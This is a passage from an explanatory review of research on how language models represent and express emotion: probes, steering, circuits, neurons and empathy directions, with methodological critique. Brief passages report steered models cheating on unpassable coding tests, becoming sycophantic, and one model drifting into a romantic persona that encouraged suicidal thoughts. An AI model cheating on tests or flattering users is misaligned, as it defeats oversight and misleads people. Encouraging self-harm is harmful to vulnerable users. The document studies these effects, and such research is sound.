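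Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state, meaning a direction that shows a character's emotion at every token, even while the character talks about something else. They generated texts in which a short introduction states how a character feels. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it, discusses a neutral topic, tells a story or talks about somebody else's emotion. They trained a probe on all five types to classify 15 emotions, for which chance accuracy is 6.7%. On unseen examples, its accuracy was 39% for neutral topics and between 71% and 83% for the other four types.

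On ordinary documents, however, the probe's readings were very low, and its top-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated texts, and the way they made those texts supports this. For the neutral topics, they attached an introduction to existing dialogues, so the dialogues themselves could not reveal the emotion. For the other types, a model that was given the emotion wrote the character's words, which may have revealed it. The probe did worst on the neutral topics, and even its 39% there could come from the introduction, which the model can still access through attention.

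Attention may also explain how a model keeps up a tone without a lasting state. The model can look back at the earlier text for every new token and reactivate the same emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule out a lasting state that their probes would miss.

The texts with hidden emotions did yield directions for "emotion deflection", which are active when a situation implies an emotion that the text does not express. When users insulted the model, it usually answered calmly, and the deflection direction for anger was active while the ordinary "angry" direction was not. Steering with the two kinds of direction also has different effects. In one prompt, David's grandmother has died and a friend offers help. Subtracting the "sad" direction produced "I'm so glad you're here", whereas adding the deflection direction for sadness produced "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." Neither reply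 is openly sad, but only the second sounds guarded, a difference in tone that a single scale from sad to cheerful would not capture.

### The writer's emotion and the reader's

An empathic reply to a frightened person should not itself sound frightened, so the model has to distinguish the user's emotion from the one it expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a person and an AI, with a random emotion assigned to each speaker. From each speaker's turns, they derived directions for that speaker's emotion and for the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The directions for the other speaker's emotion were also similar across turns, but they were almost perpendicular to those for the current speaker's emotion.

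The researchers then steered the model's reply to "Hi, Claude" by adding emotion directions. The direction for the current speaker's fear made the model plead for help, while the one for the other speaker's fear made it write "You're safe". The direction for the other speaker's anger made it apologise, and the one for the other speaker's nervousness made it write "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

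These directions look like a better basis for expressed empathy than "loving" does, because the reply depends on which emotion the other person has. However, many of the samples are barely coherent, and adding the direction for the other speaker's surprise made the model welcome the user to a luxury car dealership. Comparing the directions also gives mixed evidence. The direction for the other speaker's anger is closest to the current speaker's "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", which makes sense for an apology, but the one for the other speaker's nervousness is closest to "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the conversations may have caused some of these pairings, since a model may write more convincingly when two emotions naturally go together.

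### Warmth and agreement

Sofroniew and colleagues tested how emotion directions affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They steered the model in conversations that invite sycophantic replies, then scored its replies separately for sycophancy and harshness (needless criticism). Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction increased sycophancy. Subtracting any of the three reduced it but made the replies harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also increased harshness, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

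In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and had become scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model attributed the matches to coincidence, suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness, and acknowledged that the fear was real. When the researchers added the "loving" direction at a strength of 0.1, or a tenth of the typical length of the residual stream vector, the model called the ability a "gift", advised the user to paint "healing, and hope", and ended with a yellow heart. When they subtracted "loving" at the same strength, the model kept its arguments about coincidence but no longer mentioned the fear. Subtracting "calm" made it swear and order the user to see a psychiatrist immediately.

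Adding the "loving" direction therefore changed the model's judgement as well as its tone. In the dog example, adding it could turn an honest answer about going to the vet sooner into an assurance that the dog never suffered.

The direction may mix affection with trust. On its own, it makes the model more likely to write "treasure", "loved" and a heart symbol, and less likely to write "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly". If the loving stories contain little doubt, the subtraction would build trust into the direction, just as it builds in length when warm texts are longer. Alternatively, the model may have learned from human writing that affectionate people rarely contradict each other. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by deriving a direction from warm and flat replies that all disagree with the user. If adding that direction made replies warmer but no more sycophantic,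 the original one probably contained more than warmth. Pleasantness in general may also encourage agreement, since "happy" and "calm" had the same effect as "loving".

Emotion directions can change behaviour without changing the tone. In programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" direction at a strength of −0.1 and about 70% of the time at +0.1. In one transcript where adding "desperate" led to cheating, the text showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" also led to cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

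Adding emotion directions came closest to changing only the tone when the researchers asked the model "What just happened?" at the start of a conversation. With every direction they tried, the model still said that it lacked the context or asked for details. Adding "happy" produced exclamation marks, and adding "angry" put a word in capitals. Most of the other directions made little difference, although the strength was 0.5, five times as high as in the sycophancy example.

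The results show that the "loving" direction can influence both tone and judgement, but not that ordinary warm replies depend on it. Subtracting a multiple of a direction can push the activations past zero to the opposite side, so it is not the same as ablating the direction.

### What post-training changed

Companies train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a large amount of mostly human text. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, using the same directions for both versions. They gave each version neutral questions and emotionally difficult messages and took readings at the colon. The table shows the average reading over all the prompts for some of the 171 directions.

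| Direction | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| sympathetic | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| loving | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 |
| playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |
| spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 |

"Empathetic" had the highest average reading of all the directions in both models, so the assistant's empathetic manner seems to come largely from pretraining. Post-training raised the readings for sombre emotions and lowered those for exuberant ones. The readings shifted in much the same way on neutral and difficult prompts (r = 0.90), so the change was not specific to difficult prompts. The comparison assumes that each direction means the same thing in both models. The researchers consider this plausible but did not derive separate directions for the earlier model.

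One of the difficult messages comes from a user who says they have stopped talking to friends and family because only the AI really listens. Before post-training, the model wrote that it was "honored by your trust" and proposed continuing their "special connection" while the user also sought understanding elsewhere. After post-training, it wrote that it was concerned and called the isolation a warning sign. The "empathetic" and "loving" directions were highly active in both cases.

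This example complicates the link between warmth and sycophancy. Adding the "loving" direction made the model more agreeable, but post-training made it less flattering while the average "loving" reading rose slightly. A model can therefore become more willing to disagree without a drop in this reading, though the reading does not measure whether users would still find the blunter reply warm. Sofroniew and colleagues recommend training models to combine honest disagreement with warmth, as a trusted adviser would.

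### Tone and character

An assistant's manner usually stays recognisable for a whole conversation, which suggests looking for directions that represent a character. Researchers have derived such directions, often called persona vectors, for individual traits, including sycophancy and "evilness", by comparing mean activations under contrasting prompts. Persona vectors are derived by contrasting ways of behaving across many situations, whereas emotion directions are derived from stories that differ in what a character feels in one situation.

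In an article, Anthropic describes a direction for the assistant's character as a whole, which it calls the Assistant Axis. Researchers told three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. They recorded the activations over many replies and took the difference between the mean for the assistant and the mean for the other characters.

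This direction closely matched the direction in which the characters varied most. Consultants and analysts were near the assistant's end, while ghosts and hermits were at the other. The direction looked very similar in versions of the models without post-training, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to adopt a new identity, sometimes with an invented human past. At high strengths, they sometimes wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever the prompt. A direction for who is speaking can also change the style, because a ghost and an analyst write differently and the subtraction retains their average differences in both wording and outlook. Having every character write in the same plain style could reduce this overlap.

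A model's position on the axis can change gradually over a conversation. In thousands of simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant during coding and most writing tasks but drifted away in therapy-like exchanges and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability and requests for a particular author's voice both predicted drift. In one conversation, Llama gradually presented itself as a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. As in the steering experiments, its judgement worsened as its affection grew. Activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move along the axis, prevented this behaviour.

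A model's tone can drift gradually without a lasting emotional state, because its earlier replies are part of the text from which it generates the next one. After several tender replies, each new reply can be slightly more intimate than the last, even if the model selects its tone anew for every phrase. The model's character may make some tones more likely than others. The effects of post-training fit this idea, since the same emotion directions became more or less active as the model learned its role.

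The evidence for this division combines emotion results from Claude with drift results from the three open models. A better test would track both the "loving" readings and the drift in one model during a long conversation about the dog's death, with and without activation capping. Readers would also rate the warmth of the replies. If capping stopped the model from posing as a companion but left its replies equally warm, tone and character would be at least partly separable.

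## Neurons and attention heads that produce emotional expression

A direction such as "loving" is a pattern in the residual stream, and finding it doesn't show which components put it there. Since the stream is the sum of what the heads and neurons add, one can ask how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues did this for the tone of short replies in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They combined the largest contributors into "emotion circuits", one for each of six emotions, and report that boosting a circuit gave replies the intended tone 99.65% of the time. The components do control tone in Llama, but their control is patchy in Qwen, and there is little evidence in either model that they form a circuit in the sense of a traced computation.

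### Six replies to each event

The researchers needed replies that differed in emotion and as little else as possible. They built a dataset called SEV, for Scenario-Event with Valence, from 20 neutral first-person scenarios on each of eight everyday themes, such as work, housing and travel. Every scenario has a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, for a total of 480 events. In one scenario, the narrator submits a weekly report, and the manager either praises it and asks for a presentation, notes the milestones, or wants it redone. The event descriptions contain no emotion words.

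The model replied to every event six times, under instructions to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. Subtracting the average of an event's six last-token activations from each of them works exactly if an activation is the sum of a part for the event and a part for the emotion:

h_(i,e) = c_i + u_e

The average over the six emotions is then c_i + ū, where ū is the mean of the six emotion parts. Subtracting this average from c_i + u_e cancels the event part, c_i, and leaves u_e − ū. In a real network, anger about a lost parcel may differ from anger about a pay rise, so the researchers also averaged the differences over all events.

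As with the directions from Claude, the subtraction also removes what all the emotions share, here ū. The method can therefore distinguish an angry reply from a sad one, but it may miss much of the difference between the warm reply about the dog and the flat one.

In a summary for the ICML conference, Wang and colleagues claim that, because the events contain no emotion words, any difference in the activations must come from the emotion mechanism, not the input. But the input also includes the instruction, and "Always reply in anger" and "Always reply in sadness" differ in the word that names the emotion. The subtraction does not cancel the model's representation of that word.

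### Scoring neurons and heads

If the fixed vectors that the neurons of an MLP block add to the stream are the columns of a matrix W_d, and g is the list of the neurons' activations, the block's output is W_d g. To find out how much each neuron adds along an emotion direction v, Wang and colleagues computed

β = W_dᵀ v and c = g ⊙ β

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. β is how far one unit of a neuron's activation moves the stream along v, and c is how far the neuron actually moved it in a given text.

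Suppose the stream has two numbers, the anger direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the block has three neurons.

| Neuron | Vector it adds | β | Activation g | Contribution c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | (0, 5) | 4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4, which is the projection of the block's output onto v. Neuron C is by far the most active but contributes nothing, because its vector is perpendicular to the anger direction. Neuron B's vector lies closest to that direction, but its negative activation moves this text away from anger. The researchers averaged c over many texts and ranked the neurons in each layer.

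The score measures only what a neuron adds directly. Neuron C would still score zero if it supplied the information that causes a head three layers later to add a lot of anger.

The researchers scored attention heads by ablation. They set a head's output to zero, ran the model again and measured how far the projection onto the emotion direction fell. If the projection fell from 8 to 5, for example, the head's score was 3.

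They then tested the top-ranked components together by removing or boosting the top k in every layer. To boost components, they deleted the emotion instruction from the prompt and added the emotion's average difference vector to the selected components only. In Llama, the first few neurons or heads changed the projection sharply, further ones added progressively less, and randomly chosen components had little effect.

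The published figures for Qwen are less clear-cut. Boosting the top 16 anger neurons per layer raised the projection by 109, boosting 128 raised it by 231, and boosting 512 raised it by 269, so the effect levels off. By contrast, removing the top 16 per layer lowered the projection by 397, and each doubling after that lowered it by roughly another 70 to 100, reaching 837 below the starting point at 512. The top 16 neurons have far more effect individually, but the other 496 per layer together account for more than half of the drop.

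Removing random attention heads lowers the projection nearly as much as removing the selected ones. In Qwen, removing one random head per layer lowered it by 129, more than removing the top-ranked head did for any emotion except surprise. With ten heads, the drop was 358 for random heads and 375 to 515 for selected ones. Most of the drop seems to come from losing heads of any kind. The difference is clearer with boosting, where ten random heads raised the projection by 43 and ten selected heads raised it by 105 to 306.

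### Assembling the circuits

To combine components from different depths, the researchers measured how strongly each part of the network influences the final emotional state. Counting attention and MLP steps separately, Llama-3.2-3B has 56 sublayers. In layers 21 to 25, the directions for a given emotion nearly coincide, so averaging them gave a stable reference direction. The researchers then pushed the output of one sublayer at a time along its own emotion direction, by a distance ασ, where σ is the typical size of that sublayer's output and α a small constant. The influence score is

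I = Δs / (ασ)

where Δs is the resulting shift of the final activation along the reference direction. A push of 0.5 that ends up as a shift of 1.5 gives I = 3, which means that later layers tripled it. If they merely passed it on, the score would be close to 1.

Each circuit has a budget of 560 components, an average of ten per sublayer. The researchers gave every sublayer a minimum number and divided the rest in proportion to each sublayer's influence. If the minimum were 4, the 56 sublayers would use 224 components and leave 336. A sublayer with 3% of the total influence would then get about 10 more, so the circuit would include its 14 top-ranked neurons or heads.

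The circuits for different emotions share few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many attention heads (0.454). Wang and colleagues conclude that neurons form emotion-specific subcircuits, while attention provides shared pathways for emotional context.

Chance could produce much of this contrast, because each layer of Llama-3.2-3B has only 24 heads but 8,192 neurons. If ten heads per layer were picked at random for anger and ten for sadness, on average 42% of the anger heads would also be sadness heads, and about 26% of the heads in either set would be in both. The reported head overlap of 0.454 is therefore at most moderately above chance, depending on which measure the researchers used and how many heads the budget gave each layer. Two random picks of ten neurons would overlap by only about 0.1%, so the reported neuron overlap of 0.056 is dozens of times what chance would give.

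The shared heads may not be specific to emotion either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and two knowledge tests. It tested five models, one of them the Llama model that Wang and colleagues used. Circuits built from heads and whole MLP blocks shared most of their components across tasks, whether or not the tasks were related. With one of the two search methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific, but the neurons varied between examples of the same task. One could test whether the shared heads have anything to do with emotion by repeating the selection on replies that differ in formality or length and checking whether the same heads rank highest.

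### How well the circuits control tone

In the main test, Wang and colleagues gave the model new events without an emotion instruction, boosted one circuit and had an LLM judge whether the reply's style matched the intended emotion. They compared this with steering and with naming the emotion in the prompt. They doubled the strength for the circuits in Qwen. The table gives the percentage of replies that matched.

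| Emotion | Llama, steering | Llama, circuit | Llama, prompt | Qwen, steering | Qwen, circuit | Qwen, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 18.3 | 95.8 |
| Sadness | 96.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 4.9 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Happiness | 99.6 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Fear | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| Surprise | 67.7 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
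| Disgust | 93.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Average | 91.22 | 99.65 | 98.96 | 32.5 | 66.2 | 91.7 |

In Llama, the circuits clearly outperformed steering, although surprise alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap. They outperformed the plain prompt by 0.7 percentage points. In Qwen, the circuits did twice as well as steering but much worse than the prompt, and they made fewer than 20% of replies sound angry.

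Steering Qwen towards negative emotions may be difficult because the added vectors lack something that a written instruction supplies. This seems more likely than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that safety training makes Qwen resist the steering. Qwen wrote angrily 96% of the time when asked to, so it doesn't generally avoid sounding angry, and boosting the disgust circuit never failed.

The results for Qwen also depend on whether the event is good or bad. Boosting sadness worked for 96% of bad events and 32% of good ones. Boosting happiness worked for 60% of bad events and 100% of good ones, and boosting anger worked for 39% and 7.5%. Wang and colleagues describe their emotion directions as independent of context, which fits the Llama results. But in Qwen, boosting a circuit mostly strengthens a tone that the event already makes likely.

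The test was easy to pass. The judge was told the target emotion and asked only whether the text matched it. This is a more leading question than asking which of the six emotions the text expresses. Replies in the original collection had at most two sentences, and the test used the same prompts with the emotion left out, so a single exclamation could determine the judge's answer. Wang and colleagues cite "Whoa?!" as an example of strikingly natural tone. A text that opens this way sounds surprised, but it is harder to sustain a tone over a page or make it suit the reader.

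In Llama, the anger circuit produced an angry reply to 98.75% of the good events, and these replies counted as successes. That is impressive control, but an empathic writer would hardly ever answer good news with anger, so the test does not show how the model chooses a fitting tone.

### A higher projection is not an angrier text

In the removal experiments, Wang and colleagues scored only the projection, not the replies, and their figures for Qwen show how far the two measures can diverge. Boosting ten heads per layer raised the projection by 213 for anger, 151 for disgust and 136 for happiness. Boosting 512 neurons per layer raised it by 269, 304 and 255, respectively. In the text test, the success rates were 18% for anger, 100% for disgust and 87% for happiness, although the projection increases would lead one to expect anger to be about as easy to produce as happiness.

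The comparison is loose because the text test used the assembled circuits and twice the strength, but there was no sign in the projections that anger would fail. A large drop in projection after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the reply would have become calmer. Scoring the replies after removing the anger circuit, with the instruction to be angry still in the prompt, would show directly whether they become calmer.

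### Controlling components and tracing a circuit

Tracing a circuit means identifying what each component computes and how the next component uses the result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a model gets from a city to the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changed the model's output by steering those sets. An explanation like this can be used to make predictions, such as that replacing the state at the intermediate step should change the capital the model outputs.

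Wang and colleagues chose the neurons and attention heads in their emotion circuits by their effect on the emotion direction in the same layer, and weighted sublayers by perturbing them one at a time. They did not test whether, for example, a neuron in layer 8 has its effect through a particular head in layer 15, or which parts of the described event either one responds to. Their conference summary describes mechanisms that researchers can locate, interpret and intervene on, but the experiments mainly support the claim about intervention.

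The intervention is also closer to ordinary steering than it looks. Boosting adds a fixed list δ to the activations of the selected neurons, after the network has computed them. The output then becomes

W_d(g + δ) = W_d g + W_d δ

and the extra term W_d δ is the same for every text. In the example with three neurons, raising A's activation by 1 always adds (5, 0) to the stream, whatever A was doing. The same holds for heads, because the researchers added the vectors just before a multiplication by a fixed matrix. Boosting a circuit is therefore mathematically the same as steering with a separate fixed vector at each of the 56 sublayers.

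Wang and colleagues contrast their method with steering that adds a single global vector. Their method's advantage might come mostly from adding vectors in many places rather than from the choice of components. A fairer baseline would steer at every sublayer with the complete difference vector, or with vectors built from random components and scaled to the same length. If these baselines did equally well on the text test, selecting the neurons and heads would have contributed nothing to the control of emotional expression.

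Even a more careful search might not yield a unique circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the two search methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that the same method produced for two different tasks shared 56%, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did.

### Neurons that respond to an emotion

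Another way to search is to look for neurons that are active when the model reads emotional text, whatever they add to the stream. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, did this in Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They used 293,715 short dialogues that another model had written, each meant to convey one of the same six emotions. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active on tokens from each emotion and rescaled the six rates to shares p_e that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy

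H = −Σ p_e log p_e

A neuron that is active only on disgust has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on all six emotions has an entropy of log 6, about 1.79. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as emotion neurons. Taken literally, the formula also favours rarely active neurons. A neuron active only three times in the whole collection, always on disgust, would count as perfectly specialised.

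Lee and colleagues then masked the neurons for one emotion and asked the model to label dialogues. In the smaller model, masking the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the larger model, accuracy on disgust barely changed, while accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83%.

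The proposed explanation for the missing effects is backup, in which other neurons take over when the emotion neurons are masked. Backup is common in these networks, but this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because results can count as evidence for emotion neurons whether or not masking lowers accuracy. Testing it would require identifying the substitutes and masking them as well. Overlap between the sets of neurons for different emotions does not reveal the substitutes. In the smaller model, about 48% of the anger and disgust neurons coincide, yet masking the disgust neurons had a very large effect on disgust.

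Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used almost the same selection rule on the smaller model and added four rhetorical devices (metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm). Setting the selected neurons to zero increased accuracy for five of the six emotions, by as much as 7.92 points for anger, and for every device except sarcasm. The neurons were concentrated near the top of the model, whereas Lee and colleagues had found them mostly in its middle layers. The two teams used different texts, so the rule may partly select neurons that respond to peculiarities of the texts used.

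Zheng and colleagues developed "adaptive masking" to get consistent drops in accuracy. It selects neurons by how differently they respond to target texts and other texts, and weakens them instead of switching them off. Accuracy then fell for all ten categories, by 4 to 14 points. However, the procedure strengthens the masking whenever accuracy on a development set has not fallen. Tuning until accuracy drops would probably produce a drop for many sets of neurons, even though the final scores come from separate test data. Applying the same tuning to random neurons would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected ones.

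Some searches do find neurons that mainly affect one emotion. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models that process speech, switching off 0.5% of the neurons reduced accuracy on the emotion they were selected for by 11 to 15 points and left accuracy on the other emotions almost unchanged. Only some of the five selection methods produced this result, so the failures in text models may be due to the entropy rule used to select neurons.

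All these tests concern recognition. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, chose neurons by what they add to the stream while the model is following an instruction to express an emotion, which is the better starting point for explaining expression. (Others have used activity-based selection to look for neurons behind literary style.)

### Following emotion through a network

Circuit research on text since then has also mostly concerned recognition. In *Uncovering Sentiment Analysis Circuit in Large Language Model*, for example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components a model uses to classify sentiment. In models that take images as well as text, *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that earlier heads were specific to groups of emotions and later ones served all of them. Some neurons in the middle stage responded to causes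 of an emotion, such as killing, and later ones to the emotion itself, such as anger. The circuits of Wang and colleagues lack this kind of intermediate step.

The most complete attempt to follow emotion from input to output comes from speech synthesis. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) studies IndexTTS2, a system that reads a given text aloud in the emotion of a reference recording. A transformer inside it generates sound tokens, and a decoder turns them into audio. The paper compares runs that use the same words and speaker but differ in whether the reference recording is neutral or emotional.

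The recording enters the transformer through 32 positions at the start of the input. Copying the activations there from an emotional run into a neutral one transferred almost all of the effect. For anger, happiness and sadness, the researchers then selected 23 to 27 heads and MLP blocks using eight pairs of runs, and tested them on eight other pairs. Copying the outputs of these components into neutral runs recovered 74 to 88% of the shift along an emotion direction in the last layer, while random sets of the same size recovered 28 to 42%.

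Thirteen components appeared in all three selections. Du and colleagues tested whether these components did the same thing for every emotion by replacing their activations with those from a run with a different emotion. The reading for the intended emotion fell in 47 of 48 cases. Shared components can therefore carry different content for different emotions, and the same may be true of the shared heads in Llama.

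In the audio, the components for anger raised the pitch by 2.8 semitones, and those for sadness lowered it by 1. Du and colleagues also steered the last layer along the emotion direction, with a strength that matched or slightly exceeded the internal shift the components had caused along that direction, but the pitch changed only 17 to 27% as much. One likely reason is that copied activations vary from moment to moment, as they do in a real emotional reading, while a steering vector is constant.

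Du and colleagues do not claim to have traced every connection between the components, and they used one speaker, one recording per emotion and, for the listening test, one listener. Tone of voice also differs from tone in writing, since the words in their study were fixed in advance. But their sequence of tests could be adapted to text. The source would be the part of the user's message that reports the dog's death, and a message about a lost umbrella would be the neutral counterpart. Researchers could copy activations from the run on one message into the run on the other to find the heads that carry the difference to the start of the reply. They could then repeat the test on unseen pairs of messages, compare the result with random heads, and have people rate the finished replies.

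## Whether empathic writing is one property or several

Psychologists usually divide empathy into affective empathy, which is an emotional response to another person's feelings, and cognitive empathy, which is an understanding of them. A written reply can express either without the other, so an "empathy direction" in a language model might mix several properties that the model represents separately. Three recent studies of open models with 4 to 9 billion weights all found directions that distinguish empathic text from other text. Using these directions to make the models' replies more empathic worked less well, and for cognitive empathy it is hard to tell whether it worked at all.

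### Three components of an empathic reply

Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, introduced EPITOME, the scheme behind two of the three studies. It has one affective component, Emotional Reactions, and two cognitive ones. Interpretations communicate an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences, and Explorations ask about things the person has not said. Each component gets a score of 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Suppose a user posts, "My dog died last night. He had been off his food for days and I thought it would pass." Each of these replies is strong on just one component:

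| Reply | Emotional Reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. I feel really sad for you." | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "You must be going over those days and wondering what you missed." | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Are you blaming yourself for waiting?" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Weak versions would be "Everything will be fine", "I understand how you feel" and "What happened?" Advice alone, such as telling the user to call the vet, scores 0 on all three.

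Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers to score emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations in 10,143 replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and mental health forums on Reddit. A classifier trained on these scores then rated 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. Users gave more likes to replies with strong emotional reactions or interpretations. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more responses, as one would expect of questions. The components therefore seem to affect readers differently, however a model represents them.

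A reply can score high on interpretation even if it misunderstands the person. The annotation guidelines count speculation about someone's feelings as strong interpretation, so "You must be relieved that it's over" could earn a 2. The classifier also makes little use of the user's post, so it can recognise a reply that sounds understanding but not judge whether the understanding is correct. When Sharma and colleagues trained it without the posts, its accuracy on interpretations fell by only 0.5 percentage points on Reddit and 1.5 on TalkLife. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a similar finding, that empathy models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote.

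### A direction for putting people first

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) treats empathy as a single property and defines it by behaviour, as the willingness to interrupt a task to help someone even if the task suffers. An assistant told to book vet appointments as fast as possible would show empathy by stopping to comfort a user whose dog had died. For the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five conflicts of this kind. In each pair, one text followed a prompt to put compassion before efficiency, and the other followed a prompt to treat everything in the scenario as "variables to be optimized".

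Cadile ran these texts through Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama model retrained to remove its safety restrictions. The difference of means from 35 pairs separated the texts in the other 15 almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.996 and 1 at each model's best layer. In Phi-3, the AUROC stayed at 1 when Cadile removed 41 words such as "empathy" and "compassion" from the test texts, an average of 13.5 removals per pair.

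The probe was therefore not just detecting those 41 words, but it could still recognise the unempathic texts by their own vocabulary of objectives and efficiency. Cadile suspects that the probe measures an absence of task focus, because even the empathic texts had negative projections. However, if all activations share a large component that points away from the direction, every projection will be negative, whatever the direction represents. The prompts support the suspicion better, since they contrast compassion with task focus and the subtraction cannot separate the two. The texts also differed in many other ways, since one in twenty random directions in Phi-3 reached an AUROC of about 0.86.

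Twelve texts written by Phi-3 provided a further test. Scores from Phi-3's own probe correlated with human ratings of empathy at r = 0.71, but scores from the Qwen and Dolphin probes barely correlated with those ratings (r = −0.06 and 0.18). Cadile suggests that each model represents the same concept along a differently oriented direction. This would matter if one model's probe had been applied to another model's activations, but the three models' activations have different lengths, so each probe must have been applied to its own model's activations. Each probe gives one score per text, and these scores can rank the texts in the same order even if the directions differ. More likely, the probes had picked up different properties or did not work on texts of a new kind. With only 12 texts, though, a true correlation of 0.5 is still possible.

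Steering succeeded in 65% of the tests in Qwen and 62% in Phi-3. In Dolphin, adding the direction worked 94% of the time, but subtracting it produced empty replies, fragments of code or a single repeated word. The success rate in Qwen and Phi-3 was only 50% for a scenario about suicide. The unsteered models already responded with care in that scenario, so adding the direction could not improve their replies much, though Cadile interprets the low rate as resistance to steering.

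In a game about collecting coins, adding the direction made Qwen stop to help a victim of harassment, and subtracting it made the model carry on collecting. The direction affects the model's choices, but these results provide little evidence about empathic writing, because a model could make the kind choice and describe it coldly.

### Separate directions for the three components

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, derived a direction for each EPITOME component in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each direction is the difference in mean activations, at the reply's last token, between 100 Reddit exchanges in which the reply had the component and 100 in which it did not. They tested every fourth layer and chose layer 15, where adding each direction raised the score for its own component in all three models.

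If the models represented empathy as one property, the three directions should point roughly the same way. The cosines at layer 15 show that they do not:

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Explorations and interpretations | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.53 |

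Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, compared the directions for emotional reactions and interpretations. They were nearly perpendicular in Llama and clearly different in Gemma-2-9B.

The training examples may explain why the direction for understanding someone is partly opposite to the direction for asking about them. If Reddit users who ask a question seldom interpret as well, replies with questions will contain less interpretation on average, and the subtraction used to compute the direction will include that difference. This is a simpler explanation than the model itself treating understanding and asking as partly opposite, which would be strange.

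Ha and colleagues checked this in Llama by choosing replies so that both groups had the same scores on the other two components. The cosine between emotional reactions and interpretations shrank from −0.40 to −0.12, and the one between explorations and interpretations from −0.41 to −0.14, so most of the apparent opposition came from the choice of replies. The resulting directions are nearly perpendicular, which fits several properties better than one. But this is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and noise from small samples also pushes cosines towards zero.

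### A sign flip that follows from algebra

Ha and colleagues also tried to remove what the three directions have in common by subtracting from each the part that the other two could account for, and then compared the remainders. The cosines involving interpretations kept almost exactly the same size but changed sign. In Llama, for example, the cosine between explorations and interpretations went from −0.45 to +0.45. They attribute the flip to the removal of a different shared part from each direction, but we can't learn anything about the models from it.

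Take two directions a and b of length 1, with cosine c. Removing from each one its projection onto the other leaves

a′ = a − cb and b′ = b − ca

Multiplying these out gives

a′·b′ = c − c − c + c³ = −c(1 − c²)

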